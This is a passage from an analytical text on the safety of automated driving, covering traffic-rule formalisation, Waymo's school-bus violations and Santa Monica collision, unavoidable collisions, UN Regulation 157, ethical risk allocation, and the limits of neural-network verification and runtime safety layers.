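Guaranteeing that a policy obeys the rules is harder on roads. The ships made a decision every 10 seconds in open water and knew the other vessel's exact position. There was only one other vessel, because the sea rules do not cover encounters among three. In such an encounter, a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another, and the rules do not specify which duty comes first. A car at a busy junction may face several road users at once. The guarantee also covers only the rules as the researchers formalised them, so if they translated a rule incorrectly, the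 policy would provably obey the wrong rule.

### School buses and red lights on public roads

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars have a validation layer that checks their plans against traffic law, but they have repeatedly driven past such buses.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA says a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing close to children getting off. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

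In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while its signals were still on. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that a car waiting for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Both rules were reasonable, but the rule against blocking priority vehicles wrongly overrode the rule to wait until the bus's signals were off.

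A rulebook that ranked stopping for the bus above keeping out of its way would have settled that conflict, but the violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported in January that the Austin count had risen to 23. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Even a perfect formula would have failed here, because it depended on whether the signals were active, and that input was wrong.

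In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. According to The Straits Times, the regulator said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, is also examining the Austin cases and has not yet determined their probable cause.

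NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. When it opened the inquiry in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, NHTSA listed 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights and against the direction of traffic. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of them, a Tesla approached a red light, continued into the junction and was then involved in a crash, according to Carrier Management (2025).

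All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge* reported that NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations by December 2025. That month, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for data to assess whether FSD can detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and respond to them correctly. The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had not found a defect.

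Failures of detection and failures of response need different remedies. A check against a formal rule about red lights could stop a car that detects a red light and drives on anyway, but it does not help if the car fails to detect that the light is red, because the rule would not be triggered. The reports do not distinguish between the two failures, and they do not show what part RL played in either company's case.

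### What is hard to write down

Some legal terms are vague because lawmakers want drivers to use their judgement. German law forbids driving so slowly "without good reason" that it impedes traffic, and lets drivers leave the right-hand lane when traffic is dense enough. It doesn't define a good reason or dense traffic. Esterle and colleagues had to define dense traffic themselves, and chose at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres.

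Researchers can also derive such limits from recordings. Manas and colleagues describe a method that analyses hundreds of lane changes to determine how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. This resembles how a court decides what is reasonable, but it can turn bad habits into rules. If developers base the safe distance on what most drivers do, and most drivers follow too closely, the car will too.

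A police officer's signal generally overrides traffic lights and signs, and this is easy to write as an exception to each rule. It is harder to determine whether an officer has told this car to go. The officer may be waving at the next lane, and a passer-by who makes the same gesture has no authority. The system that distinguishes these cases will probably be a trained network, so a formal guarantee would depend on a judgement that nobody can prove correct.

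Traffic rules can also conflict with each other. In Germany, when a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles merge one at a time, but on a motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulations do not make merging in turn an exception to the right of way. A driver may not force the merge if others refuse to cooperate, and courts often divide the blame after a collision. Anyone who writes the two rules as formulas must choose which takes priority, because lawmakers have not.

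Rules also differ between places. A right turn on red is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries. One proposed solution is to look up the local law and have a large language model interpret it. In an example from Manas and colleagues, a car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, and the model infers that the car should stop. They warn that such models can output rules that don't exist or misinterpret exceptions. A safer alternative is for legal experts to write the rules in restricted English, which a program then translates predictably into temporal logic. Either way, someone has to keep the rules up to date, and most researchers have formalised only a small part of any traffic code.

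People also follow customs that contradict the written law. Many drive slightly above the speed limit, and one formalisation that Manas and colleagues describe allows a 5% tolerance to match how police enforce the limit. At a four-way stop, drivers creep forward to show they intend to go, which can be a violation if they do it too early. A car that never creeps forward may wait a very long time. Manas and colleagues suggest that future laws may give automated cars limited flexibility, but for now a developer who programs a car to follow such customs is choosing to break the law.

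## What happens when a collision cannot be avoided?

A car that follows every traffic rule can still be unable to avoid a collision, for example when a child runs out from behind a van or a lorry crosses the centre line. Legal safety covers only collisions that the ego vehicle causes, so it does not protect the child. The car can still influence how hard it hits and sometimes whom it hits. Someone must also decide whether the collision was unavoidable, because that often determines whether the car is blamed.

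### States with no way out

Roboticists have an exact term for this situation. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever path the robot follows. For a car in state s, this means that

for every sequence of actions u, there is a time t at which the car, starting from s and following u, hits an obstacle.

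A state is an inevitable collision state if every possible action leads to a collision, even though some actions may lead to a later or milder one than others.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a person appears 10 metres ahead and stays in its path. Parked cars on one side and oncoming traffic on the other leave no room to swerve. The car brakes at 8 m/s² from the first instant, so its speed v when it reaches the person is given by

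v² = 15² − 2 × 8 × 10 = 65

The car hits the person at about 8.1 m/s, 0.87 seconds after the person appeared. Braking could not prevent the collision, but it left the car with 65/225, or 29%, of its initial kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed.

If the lane alongside is empty, the car might still be able to avoid the collision by swerving. Without braking, it covers the 10 metres in 0.67 seconds. If it could accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² throughout, it would move 1.8 metres across, and a car 1.8 metres wide needs only about 1.2 metres to clear a person standing in the middle of its path. But if the steering takes 0.2 seconds to take effect, the car moves less than 0.9 metres across and hits the person at almost full speed, because braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip and a car swerving this hard can hardly slow down.

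Whether a collision can be avoided also depends on what the person does next. Someone who keeps running may be clear of the car by the time it arrives, and braking gives them an extra 0.2 seconds. The planner therefore has to predict the person's movement before it can classify the state, and a wrong prediction can make it treat an avoidable collision as unavoidable.

*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a robotics textbook, explains that the set of states from which a collision cannot be avoided becomes much larger as speed increases. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 1.6 metres to stop from 5 m/s, 14 metres from 15 m/s and 56 metres from 30 m/s. If an obstacle appears within that distance and the car cannot steer around it, the car is in an inevitable collision state.

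Some roboticists settle for a weaker guarantee that the robot will be standing still if a collision occurs. A stationary car adds no energy to the impact, which protects pedestrians well but does less for the people inside. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County by the time the L.A. Times published *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), and the Waymo was stopped in 82 of them.

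### Counting from an earlier moment

Suppose the person in the example came out from behind a parked van. Once the person appears, the car cannot avoid the collision, but it could have prevented it by slowing down three seconds earlier. The table shows how fast the car hits a person who appears 10 metres ahead if it brakes at 8 m/s², either at once or after a 0.3-second delay.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, braking at once | Impact speed, 0.3 s delay |
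|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 8.1 m/s | 11.7 m/s |
| 13 m/s | 3.0 m/s | 8.4 m/s |
| 12 m/s | stops in time | 6.4 m/s |
| 11 m/s | stops in time | 3.7 m/s |
| 10 m/s | stops in time | stops in time |

With the delay, slowing from 15 to 10 m/s before the van turns a serious collision into a near miss. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car would have to start slowing about 31 metres before the point where someone could appear 10 metres ahead. For a single van, this adds about a second to the trip. On a street lined with parked vans, the car would have to keep to the lower speed, and a kilometre would take 100 seconds instead of 67.

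Anyone who calls a collision unavoidable therefore assumes that the car's speed beforehand was acceptable. Mobileye defends such speeds by arguing that society already accepts the risk from human drivers. A critic can reply that people drive past vans at 15 m/s out of habit, and that an automated car has no reason to copy them.

In reinforcement learning, a collision penalty lowers the return of every action that led up to the collision, including the decision not to slow down, so designers don't have to choose how far back to count. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, an action taken three seconds before the impact still carries 74% of the penalty. But the policy learns to slow down near vans only if the simulator hides people behind them, which Gigaflow's does not. Designers can also accidentally remove the incentive to slow down by waiving the penalty whenever a person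 appears within the car's stopping distance.

### The line in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. They must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and must avoid any collision that they can safely avoid without causing another.

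For some situations, the regulation replaces the word "preventable" with numbers. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid hitting it if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed v_rel. Inspectors measure it when the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The formula describes a car that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the other vehicle's speed.

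At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The gap shrinks by 3.5 metres before the car brakes and by 8.3 metres while it brakes. Braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, so the required gap grows faster than the speed does.

| Closing speed | Threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
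| 15 m/s | 1.60 s | 24.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement.

Some collisions excused under the formula are physically avoidable. A car that responded in 0.1 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would need a gap of only 7.3 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, so it could prevent some of them. The general duty to avoid any collision that can safely be avoided would still apply in those cases.

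The numerical rules do not cover some dangerous cases. At 60 km/h, the system must keep 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead and avoid hitting it even if it brakes as hard as it can. This rule does not apply if that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. The cut-in rule is based on the vehicle keeping a constant speed, so it does not apply if the vehicle brakes after cutting in. Neither rule therefore covers a driver who cuts in 15 metres ahead and then brakes hard. The system must still try to reduce the risk, and it may not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it drives.

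The rule on pedestrians is similarly narrow. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid a person who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. The rule doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a van, because the child is hidden at first and moving faster than 5 km/h.

The regulation also uses reference driver models, which simulate a careful human driver to judge whether a collision could have been prevented. The European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two such models, covering three kinds of motorway event. These models can only brake, so a collision that a quick swerve would have prevented can count as unpreventable.

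### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo had concluded by 2020 that it could not avoid every collision. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company reviewed the collisions its cars had been in and those that simulations predicted would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In nearly all of them, including the eight most severe, another road user had broken a rule or made a mistake. Waymo therefore needed a way to decide how well its car should perform when someone else creates the danger.

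*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which represents a driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Researchers fitted the model's response times to data on real drivers. For each scenario, they simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best of the three outcomes. A real driver has to choose one of these without knowing how each would turn out.

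Kusano and colleagues point out that no human drives as well as this standard requires, because everybody looks away from the road at times. They cite a study that put the model into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. The other 16% is a rough estimate of the risk that attention alone cannot prevent once another road user has created the danger.

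Before Waymo runs cars without a driver, it tests them against the model. Engineers collect scenarios from human crashes and near misses, from the company's own driving and from experts' knowledge of the area. They group the scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. The car must do at least about as well as the model in each group, though not in every scenario. Good results with other cars therefore cannot make up for poor ones with cyclists.

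Waymo's test is more demanding than the UN's cut-in formula, and it covers city streets. But it measures how the car responds to a surprise, so a good result is only weak evidence that the car approached at a sensible speed. The test also leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. Waymo built the model, chose the scenarios and assessed the results, some of which required expert judgement.

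### Whose fault were Gigaflow's collisions?

Without a reference driver, researchers have to judge collisions one at a time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did this for the Gigaflow policy's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and sorted them as follows.

| Cause, according to the researchers | Share | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle did something unavoidable, such as swerving into the car | 55.6% | 104 |
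| The scene began with the car already touching someone, usually a pedestrian | 41.7% | 78 |
| The policy was at fault and could have avoided it | 2.7% | 5 |

Even in the last five, other factors contributed, such as perception errors in the recorded data. In one, the policy was trying to avoid a simulated car approaching fast from behind.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged for themselves whether their own policy could have avoided these collisions. The 78 scenes that began with a collision don't depend on their judgement, because no driver could have prevented those collisions. The other 104 are harder to assess. When another car swerves without warning, it may be too late to avoid it, but a more cautious policy might not have been driving beside that car. The researchers do not describe a written test for what counts as avoidable, or how far back they looked for an alternative.

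The result depends heavily on this judgement. Excluding only the impossible scenes leaves 109 collisions, about 22 times the five that the researchers attribute to the policy. They published videos of every collision, so others can check their classifications. A stronger audit would have outside reviewers classify the videos without knowing which policy was driving, or run a reference driver through the same scenes from a few seconds earlier.

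The researchers' verdicts on the other two benchmarks raise the same issue. In nuPlan, besides the four collisions with pedestrians who could not react, they attribute nine to sensor noise or to road users who appeared inside the car's outline, and two to drivers who ran red lights. In CARLA, pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road caused 20% of all recorded infractions. The researchers argue that a policy could prevent these only by adapting drastically to that one kind of scenario. The criticism is fair, because pedestrians dart out far more often in the benchmark than in real life. But it also means that the car could have avoided the collisions by slowing down more than the researchers considered acceptable.

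### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road, emerging from behind a large SUV.

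The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in clear, dry weather. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At that speed, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the lower impact speed comes from starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner.

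The comparison supports Waymo's claim about the car's reactions, although the company produced both numbers and the NTSB has not published an impact speed. But the model was applied to the "same situation", in which a car was already travelling at 17 mph beside a queue of vehicles at school drop-off time. The comparison therefore does not account for the possibility that a careful parent who knew the street might have been driving at 10 mph.

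Based on Waymo's figures, a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the girl had appeared at the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph and braking as hard would have stopped before reaching her. The point of impact suggests that she had almost crossed the car's path, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her even without stopping.

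The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That may be right, but a car that left the school zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating at about 1 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.

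Two federal investigations have yet to settle these questions. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. NHTSA opened an inquiry five days after the collision into whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and said the inquiry would examine the car's intended behaviour around school zones, including whether it keeps to the speed limit. NHTSA has since asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect groups of children. The inquiry was still open in late 2026, according to *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu.

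NHTSA thus starts its assessment of the car's behavior at an earlier moment than Waymo does. Both could be right if the car reacted faster than any person could have but was already driving too fast for a street full of children.

### Choosing whom to endanger

When a car cannot avoid every collision, it may still be able to choose between them. Philosophers usually discuss this as a dilemma in which the car must hit one person or another. In practice, the car mostly chooses how to divide small risks among people. For example, when a car passes a cyclist while another car approaches, its position in the lane affects how the risk is divided between the cyclist and the people in the oncoming car.

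Harm-weighted planning makes this division explicit. For each road user, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. Suppose a collision would cause a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist and 0.2 to the people in the oncoming car, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities below are invented and are given in collisions per million passes.

| Position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with car | Cyclist's risk | Car occupants' risk | Total risk |
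|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Slightly to the left | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Further to the left | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

A planner that counts only collisions rates the first and second positions equally, since both lead to five collisions per million. One that minimises total harm chooses the second. One that protects whoever is worst off chooses the third, where the greatest risk to anyone is 0.9 instead of 1.0, even though total harm is higher. Someone has to choose between these principles, since better sensors or longer training cannot settle which one to use.

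Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, account for harm in constrained training with a cost that combines the probability of a collision with its severity. The trained policy sets high-level targets for the car's motion, and conventional software turns them into a path and follows it. Because dangerous moments are rare, training replays them more often than ordinary ones.

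In simulations based on recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the policy led to 25–45% fewer conflicts than other methods that completed their task equally often, and measures of comfort stayed within 5%. This is promising for cyclists and pedestrians if the remaining conflicts are no more severe than before. However, counting conflicts doesn't measure harm or show whether the policy divides the remaining risk fairly.

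Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) address fairness directly in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Their planner, which does not use RL, estimates the risk that each possible path imposes on each road user and combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and never exceed a maximum acceptable risk. They studied the effects of these principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The principles can conflict, as the second and third positions in the table do, so the designers still have to set weights. A regulator can read those weights, but would have to infer a trained network's priorities from how it drives.

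In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving set limits on what a car may do when it cannot avoid an accident. The car must put protecting people before protecting animals or property. It may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offset victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of people injured may be justifiable, but those involved in creating a risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission also held that decisions in genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend too much on the situation to be standardised.

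These rules constrain how a planner may estimate harm. Giving a cyclist more weight than someone in a car accounts for the protection of the car body, which is not a personal characteristic. Older people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a harm model that included age would predict injuries more accurately. But it would also steer risk away from the old and towards the young, which the commission's rule appears to forbid. Minimising total harm can also conflict with the rule on bystanders, for example if driving onto the pavement would endanger one pedestrian but spare two people in the car.

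### Are dilemmas too rare to matter?

Engineers often object that such dilemmas hardly ever happen, so the effort belongs elsewhere. A true dilemma arises only if the car can no longer avoid a collision, has at least two different collisions available, can predict who would be hurt in each, and has enough control left to choose between them. In the example of the person 10 metres ahead, the car has less than a second and needs all its grip for braking. In Santa Monica, a queue of vehicles stood on one side of the Waymo, and the girl was running towards the kerb on the other. In 60 of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, the Waymo was hit from behind or while standing still, which left it little choice.

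The objection is strong against detailed rules for choosing victims. Code that runs once in a billion kilometres is almost impossible to test, and an error in it could make a car swerve into someone when braking would have been enough. Germany's commission also wanted cars designed so that critical situations, including dilemmas, do not arise. In most of these cases, the better rule is to slow down early and brake hard in a straight line.

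The objection is much weaker against harm-weighted planning, because a car divides risk between people every time it passes a cyclist or brakes with another vehicle close behind. RL designers already choose how to divide that risk when they set penalties, as Lian and colleagues did when they gave the cyclist a fixed priority. Penalizing every collision at a given speed equally is no more neutral, because hitting a pedestrian then counts as no worse than hitting a car whose occupants have airbags. A policy trained with that reward will do no more to avoid hitting the pedestrian than to avoid hitting the car.

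## What can be proved about a learned driving policy?

The weights in a reward function influence what a policy does in an emergency, but nobody can tell from them what the finished network will do. Engineers can test it, or they can try *verification*, a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case that the stated assumptions cover. When someone describes a driving system as verified, the proof may concern any of three things:

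- the network alone: for every input in a given range, its output stays within given bounds (for example, the policy never accelerates when the gap ahead is under 10 metres)
- the network and the car together: from any starting point in a given set, the car never reaches a bad state, such as a collision
- the safety layer: whatever the policy proposes, the car never executes an action that fails the layer's check

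Proving something about the network alone may tell us little about collisions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. This rules out one piece of bad advice, but the turn that the system recommends instead could still come too late.

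A proof about a safety layer doesn't involve the network, so it holds for a policy of any size. The other two kinds of proof are much harder because a computer has to work out what the trained network does.

### Proving bounds on a network's output

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by trained weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, called a ReLU, the neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A test runs one input at a time through the network, whereas a verifier works out what happens to a whole range of inputs at once.

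Suppose a tiny network slows a car down when it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the car's distance from the centre in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The output is a reduction in speed, in m/s:

reduction = 2 · ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(−x)

Engineers want to prove that the reduction never exceeds 3 m/s when x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too loose to prove the 3 m/s limit. The true maximum is 2, because the car cannot be left and right of the centre at the same time. The method does not account for this because it treats each neuron's range separately.

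One remedy is case splitting. If x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, and if x is negative, the first one does. The reduction is at most 2 in both cases. The other remedy is to bound each neuron's output by a formula in x. Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Doubling both bounds and adding them gives (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2, which proves the property without splitting.

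These linear bounds also become loose in a large network, so the best verifiers combine the two methods. They calculate linear bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they have proved every piece or found an input that breaks the property. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that graphics processors can handle many pieces in parallel.

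This is difficult because each ReLU neuron can be active or inactive, so a network with n neurons may have 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is always fast. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks with 300 without checking all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ cases, because most neurons never needed to be split into active and inactive cases.

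Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Some of the original aircraft checks took days or never finished, while the 2026 verification competition allowed less than two minutes for each problem. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It also won a second track, which included 50 problems about cruise control. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 40 times as many as TerraZero's driving policy.

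A verifier still might not be able to handle TerraZero's policy in traffic, because the range of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. In the problems for the largest network, the verifier checks whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change the label the network gives it. A useful property of a driving policy would have to cover every arrangement of dozens of vehicles and pedestrians, and over such a wide range most neurons could be either on or off.

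The verifiers are also sometimes wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result from the winner, and 94 from the fourth-placed program that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof could fail in the car. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

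### Proving that the car stays safe

In a closed loop, the network's action changes the car's position and speed, which become the network's next input. Akinwande and colleagues describe each step as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B · u(xₜ) + ε) · δ

Here xₜ is the state of the car at step t, F describes how the state changes without control, u is the network's output and B is the effect of that output on the car. ε is a disturbance such as wind, and δ is the length of the step. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this for each step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that calculating the exact set is generally intractable, so the verifier uses a larger one that is certain to contain it. If none of these sets includes a collision, the car is safe for the steps checked.

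The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a controller corrects a car's speed once a second by the difference between 30 m/s and the current speed. A car that starts between 29 and 31 m/s reaches exactly 30 m/s after one second. A verifier that bounds the controller and the car separately finds a speed between 29 and 31 and a correction between −1 and +1, so it puts the next speed between 28 and 32. The range doubles every second, and after five seconds it runs from −2 to 62 m/s. To avoid this, Akinwande and colleagues treat the network and the car's motion over all the steps as one large calculation, which preserves the link between speed and correction. They report significant improvements over earlier tools. They still call scale the central obstacle, because the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and vehicle dynamics of real autonomous systems.

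The driving tasks in the 2026 closed-loop competition show how far there is to go. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set two:

| | Cruise control | Driving to a target |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 1 layer of 500 neurons |
| Start | 79–100 m behind another car, at 30.0–30.2 m/s | inside a square 0.05 units wide, about 10 units from the target |
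| Other traffic | one car, which suddenly slows down | none |
| To be proved | the car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | the car reaches the target within 10 seconds |

The network in the second task has about 3,500 parameters, a thousandth of TerraZero's, and it learned by imitating a conventional controller. The car is a simplified model with four variables: two coordinates, a steering angle and a speed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of car in its tests.

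Both tasks also end after a few seconds. Proving lasting safety requires induction, as it does for safety layers, based on a set of states that contains no collisions and that the car never leaves. The network competition includes such problems, but only for systems with two to six variables, while a street scene with 96 road users, the most that Xiaomi's policy can receive, has hundreds.

### How a car can crash despite a proof

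Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a safety layer on a racing car one tenth of normal size and in a simulator. Twenty times a second, the layer calculates everywhere the car could be during the next second if it keeps its current steering and throttle commands. If this area touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a backup program takes over and steers towards the widest gap. The researchers tried the layer with three controllers, including a network that had learned by imitation to steer from camera images. Adding up their results gives the number of one-minute simulated races in which a collision occurred:

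| Controller | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Trained network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The layer prevented most of the network's collisions, but the controller that was already good at avoiding obstacles did slightly worse with it. All ten of that controller's collisions with the layer happened at the lowest speed setting, 0.5 m/s. The backup program drives the car at 0.3 m/s at most, so the other cars, which were moving at 0.5 m/s, may have run into it, although Musau and colleagues don't explain these collisions. They point out that they have a proof for their calculation of reachable states but not for the whole system, because they had not verified the backup program.

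Proofs about driving depend on assumptions about the car, its perception, other road users, computing time and what counts as safe. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the theorem is true.

Engineers may prove the wrong property. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Miller, Zeitler and colleagues criticise the popular method of switching to a backup only when the predicted path becomes unsafe, because by then the backup may be unable to help. For example, a layer that rules out only collisions within the next second can work correctly and still let the car get too close to a wall to stop. Musau and colleagues eliminated their remaining collisions by looking much further ahead, but the backup program then had to drive far more of the time.

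The model of the car may not match the real one. In the earlier example of a safety layer, a car at 15 m/s with 22 metres of clear road could hold its speed for another half second and still stop, provided that it could brake at 8 m/s². On a wet road where it manages only 5 m/s², it reaches the end of the clear stretch at about 9 m/s. Engineers can allow for this by giving each quantity in the model a range instead of a single value. Musau and colleagues measured what that costs:

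| Uncertainty in the car's model | Network in control, exact position known | Network in control, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% of the time | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 35% | 39% | 33% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

With 45% uncertainty and an estimated position, the reachable area was so large that the layer almost never let the network control the car. A developer can therefore make a safer assumption about the car, but the car will then drive more cautiously.

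Errors in perception are harder to express as a range. A network may provably read a traffic sign correctly under every small change to the pixels of one photograph, and still misread the sign when a branch covers half of it. One set of problems in the 2026 network competition is meant to cover more kinds of variation by attaching a second network, which generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance is right for every image the generator can produce within a given range. If the generator never produces an overturned lorry in low sun, the proof does not cover one. A policy that receives a list of road users avoids this problem, but a proof that it brakes for every pedestrian on the list does not cover pedestrians the cameras missed.

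Assumptions about other road users can fail too. Musau and colleagues assumed that the other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second, which is reasonable on a small racetrack. On a road, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² will be 4 metres behind its predicted position after that second.

Finally, the computer has to finish in time. When each calculation was allowed 10 milliseconds on the small car's own computer, up to 1.6% finished late, or about one every three seconds. Allowing 25 milliseconds reduced this to 0.03% or less. A late answer is harmless if the car meanwhile follows a plan it has already verified, as in Pek and Althoff's design, but not if it executes the new action unchecked. To save time, *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) replaces the slow calculation with a network that estimates the reachable set directly.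 That network can also be wrong, and Musau and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind offered only statistical guarantees.

### Cheaper proofs

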